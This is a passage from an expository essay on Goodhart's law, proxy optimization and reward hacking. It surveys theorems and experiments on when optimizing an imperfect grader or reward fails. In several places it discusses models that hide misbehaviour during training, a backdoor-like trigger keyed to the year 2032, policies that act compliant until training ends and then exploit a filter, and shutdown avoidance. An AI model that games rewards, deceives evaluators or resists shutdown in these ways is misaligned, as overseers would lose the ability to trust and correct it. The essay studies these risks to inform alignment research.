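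The theorem applies only to models that make some errors, and it is possible for a model to make none. The researchers trained a simpler network, whose structure suited the task, on unlimited data, and it separated the spheres perfectly. When they limited the same network to a million training points, 325 of the 500 coefficients that determine its boundary were wrong. Its estimated error rate was still only about 10⁻²⁰, so finding a mistake by random sampling would take about 10²⁰ draws, but anyone who could read the coefficients could work out where the mistakes were.

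Gilmer and colleagues found that the sphere result may not carry over to images, which are not spread evenly over a sphere. For MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, they constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the data but lay at an average distance of 6.59 from a typical image. A real network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of only 1.3, so the geometry of the data did not force its errors to be that close. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* likewise says that the sphere result probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself. The result does prove that a tiny share of errors can be close to almost every input.

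### When harder selection still helps

In the best-of-N example, U was exactly right on nearly every input, but most real proxies are slightly wrong everywhere. For these proxies, whether strong selection raises V depends largely on the *tails* of the distributions of V and the gap, meaning how quickly larger values become rarer. A normal distribution has light tails, so values ten standard deviations from the mean practically never occur, while a power law has a heavy tail, so enormous values sometimes occur. An input with a very high U must have a high V, a large gap, or some of both, and the tails determine which is more likely.

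*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) works out what happens under several combinations, assuming that the gap is independent of V.

| Target V | Gap | Effect of selecting for ever higher U |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | V keeps rising, although its correlation with U among the selected inputs slowly fades |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Exponential | V rises, then levels off |
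| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Power law | V rises, then falls back to its average without selection |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail than V | U becomes an excellent guide to V |
| Power law | Power law with a much thicker tail than V | Among the selected inputs, higher U comes to mean lower V |

In the third case, the error ends up favouring low values of V even though it is independent of V. Suppose that only inputs with U of at least 10 survive. An input with V = 0 then needs a gap of at least 10, while one with V = 1 needs only 9. Under a power law, the average overshoot grows with the gap required. With the exponent in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's illustration, it is two thirds of that gap. Survivors with V = 0 therefore average a U of about 16.7, while survivors with V = 1 average 16, so raising the threshold further favours the worse inputs. With an exponential error, the average overshoot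 is the same for every input, which explains why V levels off.

Even a high correlation between U and V can fail to protect against strong selection. For a bounded target with a heavy-tailed error, El-Mhamdi and Hoang warn against selecting a fraction of inputs smaller than about √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation before selection. This limit is roughly the top half when ρ is 0.9 and the top 14% when ρ is 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. With normal errors, their rough formula implies that a proxy with a correlation of 0.99 would still be informative among the top two inputs in every 100 billion.

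They also simulated a recommendation system whose designers underestimate how much people's tastes shift towards what they have been watching. Across 100,000 randomly drawn versions of the system, the proxy and the target had a correlation of 0.8. The version with the highest proxy score had a target score of 986, while the best available version had a target score of 56,539. The researchers did not regard this simple model as compelling evidence about real systems.

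Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved more general versions of the tail results. If the gap is independent of V and has a sufficiently heavier tail than V, then expected V returns to its average without selection as the threshold for U rises. If the gap's tail is lighter than any exponential and V has no upper limit, expected V grows without limit. They sampled scores from two open reward models and found that the scores were mostly consistent with light tails, which suggests that the errors are light-tailed too. But they doubted that real errors are independent of V.

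Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the independence assumption. If V and the gap are jointly normal with mean zero, variances a and b, and covariance c, then the expected V of inputs with U above a high threshold m is about m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c). As long as V varies more than the gap does, this rises with m whatever the covariance. They call the result "benign", because V keeps rising even though its correlation with U among the selected inputs fades to zero. The condition on the variances matters. If a is 1, b is 4 and c is −1.5, each extra point on the proxy lowers expected V by a quarter of a point. (Such a proxy is negatively correlated with the target from the start, so a designer who checked would reject it.)

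When the gap is heavy-tailed, its dependence on V can make the outcome much worse. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, V has a minimum of zero and the largest gaps occur where V is small. Selecting for U then drives expected V to that minimum, and does so faster when the gap's tail is lighter, contrary to the usual pattern. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already constructed a case in which expected V falls without limit, even though the gap averages zero and has the same variance at every value of V. It was enough for the gap to have a slightly heavier tail on very bad inputs than on others.

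These theorems mostly describe the limit of infinitely strict selection, so they can be misleading about any search that someone could carry out. In the best-of-N example, well beyond 10²³ draws, ordinary inputs with scores above 10 would start to appear, and the searcher would select them instead of the exploit. The proxy therefore works perfectly in the limit but fails badly at five million draws. El-Mhamdi and Hoang saw a similar pattern in a numerical calculation with log-normal errors, where V rose, fell and rose again, though they cautioned that the calculation might be unreliable.

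*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that, without a mathematical description of the gap, nobody can predict the point at which optimization turns harmful, and that developers therefore need to limit how far they optimize general-purpose AI systems. The example supports the first claim. We could place the turning point at 25,000 draws only because we knew how rare and how bad the exploit was.

### What testing can establish

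If a share p of inputs fail, n random tests will all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n. After n tests without a failure, a tester can therefore be 95% confident that at most about 3/n of inputs fail, which is 0.3% for a thousand tests.

This is useful if one person will use the system once. It offers little reassurance against a searcher who also has n tries, because if p really is 3/n, that searcher has a 95% chance of finding a failure. To hold a blind searcher's chance to 1%, the tester would need about 300 clean tests for every try the searcher can make. Even that would not protect against a directed search, since the limit applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the tests. Gilmer and colleagues found no errors in 20 million samples, yet they could find errors using gradients in at most 1,000 steps.

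Ordinary use can also amount to a very large blind search. Developers typically test a chatbot on hundreds or thousands of queries, but deployed chatbots process billions a day. If query i has probability pᵢ of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ), which is the hitting formula with a different p for each draw.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to extrapolate from small tests to large deployments. They estimated how likely each query was to produce a harmful answer, rather than recording only whether it did, because the probability is informative even when every sampled answer is harmless. They took the ten riskiest queries in a test set, fitted a line to how the highest risks grew with the number of queries, and extended it. Their forecasts of misuse risk among 90,000 queries, based on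 900, were within a factor of ten of the true figure 86% of the time. They assumed that deployment queries would come from the same distribution as the test queries, and their simulated attackers did not adapt to the model's answers, so the method extends blind testing to a larger scale but doesn't cover a searcher who learns from each attempt.

### Estimating failures too rare to sample

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, wants to estimate the probability of a failure without finding an example of one. Its *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) considers an AI engineering assistant that must never propose anything catastrophic. Developers can have a red team (people who look for failures) search for inputs that cause a catastrophe, then train the model on any they find. If such inputs are extremely rare, the red team may find none,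 even though users with more resources could later find some.

The alternative is to look for a mechanism inside the model. Suppose a proposal is catastrophic only if 20 internal features are active at once, and each is active on one input in 100. If the features are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. Sampling would not reveal this, but someone who understood the features could calculate it. Even a rough estimate would be useful, because a model that deliberately hides bad behaviour during training should occasionally misjudge whether it is in training. Its probability of catastrophe should therefore be much higher than a harmless model's, even if both are tiny.

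In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested the idea on three very small language models. They defined "failure" as the model ranking a particular word or word fragment first, and chose ones that this would happen to on only one random input in 100,000 to one in a billion. They ran each model on about 4 billion inputs to measure the true probabilities, then gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs, too few for random sampling to find a failure in most cases.

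The best methods used *importance sampling*. They searched for inputs that made the failure more likely by following gradients, then corrected for oversampling them, so a failure on an input they had made 1,000 times more common counted a thousandth as much. The second-best method, which also beat random sampling, relied on the model's internal activity. It split the network's final internal state into two parts, treated them as independent, and paired each first part with every second part, which turned 65,536 samples into about 4 billion artificial ones.

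Wu and Hilton also described a case in which searching for examples should fail. A cryptographic hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output. We can still easily estimate how often that output would occur by treating the outputs as random. So we can sometimes estimate the probability of a failure that no known search could find, and in that case we learn very little from an accurate estimate about whether the failure is reachable.

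In a talk a year later, *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) reported that the search-based methods were still ahead. His group had moved to simpler networks and to a conjecture they call the matching sampling principle. Under this conjecture, analysing a network's structure should allow one to estimate anything that random sampling can, at least as well. Other researchers have continued to improve sampling-based methods. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps and multiplies their probabilities. For example, nine steps with a one-in-ten chance each would give a probability of one in a billion.

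Hilton's talk described a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Someone then asked why the probability of a catastrophe on ordinary inputs would indicate its probability on adversarial ones. Hilton replied that, as in any adversarial training, someone still has to think of situations in which the model might misbehave, but they no longer have to get every detail right. For example, a fake newspaper from 2032 might fail to convince the model because it names an implausible president. If testers randomize the name and the other details they are unsure about, some version may be convincing, and a good estimator could detect the danger without anyone finding that version.

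## The difference between an optimizer and a hostile agent

An athlete who lies about his height only needs to look tall enough for the scout to sign him, and inches beyond that do nothing for him. A search over N inputs, by contrast, keeps the highest-scoring one, however many others would have been good enough.

Let R be the set of inputs a searcher can reach, and let t be the lowest proxy score U that the proxy's user accepts. An *optimizer* selects the input in R with the highest U. A *hostile agent* selects the input in R with the highest W, its own goal, among those with U of at least t. Suppose t is 7 and R contains three inputs.

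| Input | Proxy (U) | Target (V) | Agent's goal (W) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| B | 9 | 8 | 2 |
| C | 8 | −20 | 10 |

All three options pass. The optimizer picks A, which also has the highest target score, so it does no harm. The hostile agent faces the same proxy with the same exploit but picks C, which is worth 10 to it and leaves the user with −20.

This proxy ranks the three inputs correctly, which is enough for an optimizer to find the best one. But a threshold depends on the scores themselves, and C's score is 28 points too high. An optimizer therefore does harm only where an error affects the top of the proxy's ranking, while a hostile agent needs just one bad input that passes the threshold and suits its purpose.

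Suppose 1,000 inputs pass and one of them is an exploit. If the exploit is equally likely to be anywhere in the ranking, an optimizer picks it 0.1% of the time, but a hostile agent that wants it picks it every time. In practice, an optimizer usually picks the exploit more often than that, because the optimizer's curse pushes overrated inputs towards the top. The optimizer also ranks only the inputs it has found, so if its batch contained C but neither A nor B, it might well select C too.

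A hostile agent can harm the user without wanting the user to suffer. It picks C because C is worth 10 to it, not because C is worth −20 to the user. If C were worth only 1 to the agent, it would pick B, which is one point worse for the user than A. Manheim and Garrabrant require a difference in goals, but that difference does serious harm only if some input that passes is good for the agent and bad for the user.

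Each searcher is a rule for selecting from the same list of inputs, so the two also avoid the mismatch of definitions that *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, an early critique, objected to.

### Raising the threshold

If the user raises the threshold to 8.5, C fails and the hostile agent has to settle for B. At 9.5 only A passes, so the hostile agent must choose A, as the optimizer would have.

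In his taxonomy, Garrabrant suggested choosing a very simple proxy and optimizing it so hard that an adversary has almost no control over the result. Suppose people want to go to Mars. If they search for any plan that seems likely to get them there, an adversary might propose building a superintelligence that takes them to Mars but also kills them. If they accept only the fastest plan, a plan that just describes how to build a rocket could beat that proposal, because building a superintelligence may take extra time.

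He stressed that this was merely the plan he had, not a good one. The fastest trip might involve acceleration that no passenger could survive. In the example, suppose there is a fourth input, D, with U = 12 and V = −5. A user who accepts only the top score is safe from C but gets D every time. Accepting only the top score keeps hostile agents out, but it makes the user depend entirely on the proxy's highest scores, which is where an optimizer causes harm.

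### What a hostile agent needs

A hostile agent needs a goal that conflicts with the target on some input the proxy accepts. It must also know or guess that the proxy will accept that input, and be able to submit it. A short player may know what the scout is looking for, but he can't lie about his height if the scout measures him in person.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the non-profit FAR.AI, considers similar conditions for AI systems that developers train or check with a second model, the helper. It rates whether the main system could exploit the helper's errors and whether it has an incentive to. The ratings are the authors' subjective judgments.

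| What the helper does | Ability to exploit it | Incentive | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores outputs during reinforcement learning | Medium | High | High |
| Helps people oversee work too complex to judge alone | Medium | High | High |
| Serves as a base model that answers harder questions by consulting copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
| Audits the system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

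The incentive is high when the helper's score is also the training signal, and lower when a model consults copies of itself. Such a model may know its own weaknesses better than anyone, but its goal is a correct answer, so it has a reason to avoid questions its copies are likely to get wrong. According to the essay, however, a single bad answer could "infect" the rest of the chain.

An auditor is hard to exploit because the system has only partial knowledge of the tests and can't practise on them. Some auditors also inspect the network's parameters, which the system can control only indirectly, if at all. But if developers use the results to decide whether to abort a training run or change its settings, they select for systems that pass the audit. Researchers cause the same problem when they keep adjusting a model after looking at its test results.

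### Keeping the proxy secret

An employer who doesn't tell staff which metrics determine their bonuses makes those metrics harder to game. Garrabrant thought this kind of secrecy might work against adversaries that are not superintelligent, but probably not against superintelligent ones.

Secrecy deters a hostile agent more when a failed attempt carries a larger penalty. Suppose the agent in the example knows that B will pass but thinks C has only a probability q of passing. If there is no penalty for a rejection, it will try C whenever 10q is more than the 2 it could get from B, which means q must be above 20%. If a rejection exposes the agent and makes it lose 10, q must be above 60%.

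Keeping the proxy secret deters an agent very little if it can keep trying without penalty. If each guess has an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one will pass within 60 tries about 95% of the time. A more capable agent may need fewer tries because it can work out what the evaluator would probably measure, much as a basketball player who has never seen the scout's list can guess that height matters.

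The FAR.AI essay distinguishes attackers by what they know. A *black-box* attacker has only a general idea of how the evaluation might work, a *gray-box* attacker can also query the helper, and a *white-box* attacker has the helper's parameters and source code. The essay advises against relying on obscurity. Many black-box attacks by human researchers have worked without any practice on the model, and a superintelligent system might be more inventive.

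Developers also can't keep a reward model secret from a policy that learns from its scores. Training makes whatever scored well more likely, even if the policy has no information about what the reward model measures or whether there is one. Secrecy is more useful for a final check whose result never feeds back into training.

### Whether a policy in training is an adversary

Calling a policy an adversary because it learns from a reward model's scores is partly a choice of words, but the choice affects how robust people think the reward model has to be.

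The FAR.AI essay effectively treats an optimizer as a hostile agent. When a helper supplies the feedback, exploiting the helper is "part of the training objective of the main system", and the essay says this is why reward hacking (scoring well without doing what the designers wanted) is so common. Training pushes the policy toward this exploitation whether or not the policy has motives. But the essay also concedes that the "adversary" may in practice be "a relatively stupid optimization process like SGD".

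One critic of the essay didn't think this search did much harm. If the policy learns to produce outputs that the reward model overrates, people can rate those outputs, and the retrained reward model will no longer overrate them. Training then needs more human data than it would with a robust reward model, but developers already have commercial reasons to make better use of data.

A defender of the essay mostly agreed about this simple case. At worst, the policy would move from one exploit to another, which would make it useless but probably not dangerous. But the defender thought the need for extra data could be a much bigger problem than the critic supposed, perhaps growing exponentially where it would grow only linearly with a robust helper. The repair also depends on people recognizing bad outputs. When the work is too complex for them to judge, they can't correct it, and the policy may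 learn to fool them too. A helper that answered "I don't know" whenever an input was likely to fool it would reduce the problem, but the defender thought detecting such inputs was far from solved.

Another participant doubted that the repairs would ever be complete. Deliberately training models on attacks has made them more robust, but they remain vulnerable, and the participant saw no reason why retraining a reward model on the exploits a policy happens to find should work better.

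In practice, the distinction matters most once training ends. During training, a policy with its own goal would gain little by producing C, because A scores two points more and each update would shift the policy towards A. After training, a filter that accepts anything scoring 7 or above accepts both, so the policy can produce C every time. Such a policy does best by behaving like an optimizer while its scores can still change it, as the robot on the grid did. If a policy has no goal of its own, any exploits it learned through optimization tend to appear among its highest-scoring outputs, where developers can look for them.

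### Turner's case against optimizing a grader

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that some designs would make an AI system search for its evaluator's errors even if training went as planned. In these designs, an *actor* proposes plans, a *grader* scores them, and the actor's main or only aim is a high score. Suppose the developers want diamonds, and the grader estimates how many diamonds each plan will produce. A plan that gets a high estimate by exploiting the grader's errors meets the actor's aim as well as a plan that would produce diamonds, and better if its estimate is higher.

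In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Turner compares this to building a superintelligence that cares only about making toasters, then arranging the world so that it can make them only by making diamonds. There may be a way to do it, but he thinks it would be deeply unwise to try.

The design would be safe if nothing could fool the grader. Turner was 95% confident that any such grader would have adversarial inputs unrelated to what its designers wanted to measure. His reasons were that the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length, the searcher would be superintelligent, and real-world tasks rarely have crisp definitions. He also noted that nobody had found a safe grader even for making diamonds or moving a strawberry onto a plate. If the complexity of human values were the main obstacle, these simple goals should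 have been much easier.

One possible remedy is to make the grader smarter whenever the actor gets smarter, assuming that checking a plan is easier than inventing one. Turner replied that this assumption fails when the actor knows how the grader works and designs plans to fool it. He was about 90% confident that developers would fail to train a secure grader, even one somewhat smarter than the actor.

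His objection doesn't apply to everyone who compares plans. Someone who thinks of five things to do with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is evaluating plans, but he wants to have fun. He may overestimate how fun one of them will be, though with only five options he is unlikely to overestimate any of them enormously.

Turner illustrated the difference with the example of a mother whose son has been misbehaving at school. She can turn him into *value-child*, who cares about working hard and behaving well, or *evaluation-child*, who cares about doing whatever she would rate as working hard and behaving well. At first the two act alike. But the mother has a crush on the gym teacher, so evaluation-child's model of her gives slightly higher ratings to plans that involve being near the teacher, and he starts to spend his time there instead of studying. When he becomes much more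 intelligent, he discovers that a meaningless sequence of marks on a blackboard would make his model of her return a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. Value-child might be able to find the same sequence, but he has no reason to look for it, because it wouldn't help him work hard.

Evaluation-child is an optimizer whose only aim is a high rating. In the three-input example, an optimizer did no harm because the best-scoring input was also a good one. Turner claims that among all the plans a superintelligence could consider, some exploit will score higher than every good plan.

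### Values that need not survive every test

Turner uses the word "value" to mean an influence on decisions. Someone who likes candy has thousands of small tendencies, such as reaching for it when hungry or planning a trip to the shop, and would still like candy without a few of them. A grader is less robust when an actor searches for its highest score, because a single large overestimate can determine the outcome.

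Values also influence what an agent chooses to think about. An AI system that wants diamonds might realize that if it simulated a hostile superintelligence, the simulation could trick it into adopting a plan that produces none. That gives the system a reason not to run the simulation, so although it can still make mistakes, it isn't searching for them.

For this reason, Turner rejected the demand for a grader that would be right about every plan the actor might imagine. He argued that developers would need, at most, to reward the right behaviour in the situations that actually arise during training, until the system was capable enough to protect its own values. A reward function might assign an absurdly high score to some bizarre plan, but if the plan never comes up in training, the score never changes the network. He compared the training signal to a chisel, which shapes a statue without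 having to look like it.

Turner also appealed to the *non-adversarial principle*, a proposed rule that developers should never design an AI system in a way that brings it into conflict with its operators. For example, developers who don't want a system to use the internet should first try to build one that wouldn't use a connection if it had one. They should still disconnect it, but only as a backup, just as engineers put a containment shell around a nuclear reactor without planning on a meltdown. A design with an actor and a grader breaks this rule, because the actor uses computation to fool the grader and the grader uses computation to prevent that.

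The rule is hard to follow because a sufficiently capable system that looks for ways to fetch coffee will notice that it can't fetch any after someone shuts it down. Its search will then include ways to prevent the shutdown unless its designers can exclude them, and how to do that is an open problem.

### Replies to Turner

Turner accepts much of the worst-case argument, including that graders have exploits and that a capable actor could reach them. But he disputes the premise that the search favours the exploit. He thinks this is true of systems that pursue a grader's score, though not of systems that value what the grader is meant to measure.

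One critic thought Turner had shown a problem only with simple graders that never change. A better grader could learn from experience and mark a plan down for seeming "sketchy", whatever results it predicted. The critic also argued that giving the AI system values hides the conflict. If a programmer wants diamonds but the system's concept of a diamond differs from hers, she may see an exploit where the system sees an ingenious way to make diamonds. After talking to the critic, Turner blamed his own unclear writing for the apparent disagreement and specified that he objected only to systems whose main or only aim was the grader's output.

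Another critic argued that a useful AI system needs plans far better than random ones, so something must select them strongly, however the system works inside. Considering three plans instead of millions doesn't avoid this, because whatever produced those three has already done most of the selecting. The critic imagined an "almost-value-child" who values challenging work, so he enrols in harder and harder courses and his grades keep falling. Similarly, developers might accidentally reward a system for producing pictures of diamonds, or for thinking about pretty, transparent rocks, and later find it filling the universe with quartz.

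A defender of Turner's view answered that optimizing a grader adds a difficulty. Developers must get the system to care about whatever they choose, but if they choose a grader's score, they must also make sure that nothing can fool the grader. The defender also argued that an actor that pursues scores will look for the grader's errors even if training succeeds, whereas a system with slightly wrong values has no particular reason to make them worse.

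The critic replied that both designs depend on judging the system's plans accurately. Developers who can't do this will reinforce the wrong values during training, and those who can already have a robust grader. The grader can make errors as long as the actor can't exploit them. (This last point is about whether the actor can reach exploits, not whether its search favours them.) The critic added that graders have an advantage when developers don't yet know whether they want diamonds or sapphires, because the grader can favour plans that help them decide.

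By the end, both agreed that it was not obvious which design was more promising, though the defender still preferred the one based on values. Even if developers could read an actor's reasons for proposing a plan, they would have to keep checking for attempts to fool the grader, and the actor would not want those checks to work. The defender thought it would be better to use the ability to read a system's reasons to shape what it wants.

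Turner's main real-world evidence is that human values are the only known values that people find acceptable, and that nobody acquired them by learning to maximize a robust grader's output. This shows that such values can arise without a robust grader. It is much weaker evidence about how reliably developers could produce them in a machine, and Turner's distinction doesn't remove the problem of the almost-value-child.

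The consequences of failure also differ between the designs. A system that values exactly V would pick A from the three inputs even without a proxy. But if a system values pictures of diamonds, and that goal conflicts with what its developers want, it becomes a hostile agent trying to get past any filter they have kept as a backup, and its pictures need only a passing score, not the highest one.

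## Whether every imperfect proxy can be exploited

Turner was 95% confident that any grader has exploits, but did not prove it. Several groups have proved theorems that resemble the universal claim that every proxy in a class has an exploit unless it is equivalent to the target. Some cover every imperfect proxy, but the failure they prove can be trivially small. Others prove that the failure is disastrous, but only for certain proxies or for an optimizer of unlimited power.

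### Hackable pairs of rewards

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when a change that improves a policy's proxy score could make the policy worse. They used Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning, in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and a reward function assigns a number to each combination of state and action. A policy's value is its expected total reward, usually with later rewards discounted.

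J_U(π) is the value of policy π under the proxy reward, and J_V(π) is its value under the target reward. The two rewards are *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ such that J_U(π′) > J_U(π) and J_V(π′) < J_V(π). Switching from π to π′ then looks like an improvement under the proxy but is worse under the target.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1, but the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom. This proxy leaves out a third of what the owner wants, yet it is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or leaves it dirty, with nothing in between. A plan with a higher proxy score must include at least one more of the two rewarded rooms, which makes up for any loss from leaving the kitchen dirty. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning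 the attic above cleaning the other two rooms.

The first proxy is also hackable if the robot can randomize its actions. Suppose one policy cleans the attic 60% of the time and does nothing else, while another cleans the attic 50% of the time and always cleans the kitchen. The first policy scores higher on the proxy, 0.6 to 0.5, but the owner prefers the second, by 1.5 to 0.6.

Skalse and colleagues' Theorem 1 generalizes this. Suppose a set of policies contains an *open set*, meaning roughly that it includes some policy and every policy similar enough to it. If two rewards are unhackable on the full set, and neither gives every policy there the same value, then they rank those policies in the same order. The theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current step, but nothing about how the environment responds to the agent.

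As a corollary, the result holds for the set of all stationary policies (those whose action probabilities depend only on the current state). It also holds for the policies that come within any fixed distance of the best proxy score, and for those that take one action at least 99% of the time in every state. A designer therefore can't escape the result by using either restriction to exclude policies that no competent learner would adopt.

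### Why two rewards must disagree

The proof relies on *visit frequencies*, which measure how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. A policy's value is the sum of each frequency times its reward, so it is linear in the frequencies.

We can picture each policy as a point in a space with one axis for every combination of state and action. A reward function is an arrow in this space, and a policy's value rises as its point moves in the arrow's direction. If the arrows for U and V point in different directions, some step raises the value under U and lowers it under V. As long as the set of policies leaves room to move in every direction, some such step leads to another policy.

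Turning this picture into a proof takes an extra step, because averaging the action probabilities of two policies doesn't average their visit frequencies. Suppose an agent starts in the middle of a hallway. If it tosses a coin once to choose between always going left and always going right, it will reach one of the ends. If it tosses a coin at every step, it will tend to stay near the middle. Skalse and colleagues therefore had to prove that an open set of policies still produces an open set of visit frequencies.

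There is a shorter argument for policies that can remember an initial coin toss. Suppose a proxy and a target reward are unhackable. Take one policy that is best under both and another that is worst under both, and mix them by tossing a weighted coin at the start. Now suppose that under the proxy, a third policy is worth the same as a mixture with a 40% chance of the best policy, but under the target it is worth the same as one with a 60% chance. A 50% mixture then beats the third policy on the proxy and loses to it on the target, so the pair is hackable. To avoid this contradiction, the two percentages must match for every policy, which means the two rewards rank all policies the same way.

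### How small the disagreement can be

Suppose the target weights two features equally, so V = x + y, while the proxy gives the second slightly less weight, so U = x + 0.9y. Their weight vectors are only about 3 degrees apart. Yet adding 1 to x and subtracting 1.05 from y raises U by 1 − 0.945 = 0.055 and lowers V by 0.05. By Skalse and colleagues' definition, this proxy is hackable, as is one that rewards the exact opposite of the target.

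The harm an optimizer can do with this disagreement depends on which trades are possible. Suppose a fixed budget buys either 100 units of x or 105 units of y, or any mixture at the same rate. The proxy scores 100 units of x at 100 and 105 units of y at 94.5, so an optimizer buys only x. It gets a target score of 100 when 105 was available, a loss of less than 5%.

The loss can't exceed 10% for any budget as long as neither feature can be negative, because the proxy U then always lies between 0.9V and V, where V is the target. The option with the highest U must have a U of at least 90% of the best available V, and its own V is at least as high as its U. If y can fall without limit, however, an optimizer can repeat the trade forever and lose another 0.05 each time.

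Theorem 1 therefore does not prove that every imperfect proxy can be exploited. An exploit has to score high on the proxy and low on the target, but a hackable pair may consist of two excellent policies that the proxy ranks in the wrong order. The theorem sets no minimum size for the disagreement between proxy and target.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is "arguably too strict". It also treats both directions of error alike. A dishwashing robot that solved climate change but left the dishes dirty would score badly on its proxy and very well on the target, which is enough to make the pair hackable. Nobody needs to worry that a robot will discover how to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. Skalse and colleagues do worry about simple behaviours that score badly on the proxy and well on the target, because a robot might learn one early in training. Developers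 would then see both scores rise and come to trust the proxy, and the target score would fall later.

They write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", yet elsewhere they conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable "and so cannot be safely optimized". The claim that learned rewards are hackable is well supported, since a learned reward will hardly ever rank all policies exactly as people would. But it doesn't follow from the theorem that a hackable reward can't be safely optimized. The proxy with weights 1 and 0.9 is hackable, yet it can be safely optimized when the budget is fixed and amounts can't be negative.

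### Finite sets of policies

The cleaning robot's first proxy was unhackable because the robot had only eight policies, one for each combination of rooms. Skalse and colleagues' Theorem 2 covers finite sets like this one. For any target reward and any finite set containing at least two policies with different visit frequencies, some imperfect proxy is unhackable without being constant. They prove this by gradually turning the target's arrow until two policies tie, just before their order would reverse. The reward at that point is the proxy.

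*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) points out that the theorem needs one more condition: the policies' visit frequencies must not all lie on a single line. With only two policies, A and B, they always do. A reward can only rank A above B, rank B above A, or tie them, so any proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the target must reverse the target's order, which makes it hackable. The same happens with any number of policies on a line, because turning the arrow until one pair ties makes every pair tie. The correction is minor, since larger sets of policies rarely lie on a line.

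With the correction, Theorem 2 refutes the broadest version of the universal claim, which covers all imperfect proxies on all sets of policies. But it doesn't help a designer much. It guarantees that an unhackable imperfect proxy exists, but its only difference from the target may be that it treats two policies as equally good. In a toy environment with two states and two actions, Skalse and colleagues listed the 12 ways a reward function can order the four deterministic policies. In each ordering, a designer could tie exactly two of the six pairs of policies without tying all four policies.

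### How often training finds the disagreement

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) measured how often optimizing an imperfect proxy lowers the true reward. They generated grid worlds, random environments with up to 512 states, and branching trees. For each environment they drew a true reward and a second reward at random, then blended the two in different proportions to create proxies at varying distances from the true reward. They trained a policy on each proxy with increasing optimization pressure and tracked the true reward the policy earned.

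True reward fell from its peak in 19.3% of 30,400 data points. In the rest, more optimization never reduced it. Yet all of these proxies are hackable under Theorem 1, except those that were constant or equivalent to the true reward.

Both results can be true because a pair of rewards is hackable if a bad switch exists anywhere in the set of policies, while training follows only one path through that set. Karwowski and colleagues explain the path using the same geometry. The possible visit frequencies form a solid with flat faces. Training starts inside it and moves in the direction of the proxy's arrow, which also raises true reward as long as the two rewards' arrows are less than 90 degrees apart. When the path hits a face, it has to turn and follow that face, and the new direction may lower true reward. The same can happen at each further face. A fall in true reward is less likely when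 the angle between the two arrows is smaller.

The 19.3% figure measures the loss from the peak, so it includes cases where the final policy was still better than the starting one but leaves out cases where true reward rose a little and then stayed low. It also depends on how the researchers sampled environments and proxies. Skalse and colleagues cite a study by Pan and colleagues in which researchers wrote the proxies by hand, and optimization led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. A claim about most proxies could therefore be false for one collection and true for another, even though the same theorem covers both.

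Karwowski and colleagues also proved when a designer can be sure that switching from one policy to another won't lower the true reward. If the designer knows only that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ, a switch that raises the proxy score might still lower the true reward when the proxy gain per unit of distance moved is less than sin θ times the length of the proxy's arrow. In the two-feature example, θ is about 3 degrees and the limit is about 0.071. The change (1, −1.05) has a length of 1.45 and gains 0.055 on the proxy. That is 0.038 per unit, which is below the limit, so a cautious designer would stop before making it. In the experiments, stopping at this limit prevented every fall in the true reward, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

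### Proxies that leave something out

The two-feature proxy could do serious harm only if y could fall a long way. In 2020, Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell published a model in which the harm from optimization depends on how far a neglected feature can fall. Neth restates and criticizes their model in *Against Proxy Optimization*.

In the model, the world has n features, each with a lowest possible value, and raising any feature uses more of a limited supply of resources. The proxy increases with some of the features but omits at least one. If optimization converges on a state with the highest possible proxy score, every omitted feature ends up at its lowest value. Otherwise the optimizer could lower an omitted feature further and use the freed resources to raise a feature the proxy includes.

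Neth illustrates this with happiness, x, and beauty, y. The target is x + y, neither feature can fall below zero, and the budget is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The best state has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. Optimizing a proxy that measures only happiness leads to a state with about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. If the world started with 3 of each, its value falls from 6 to 4.25. If it started with 2 of each, its value rises from 4 to 4.25, even though it loses all its beauty.

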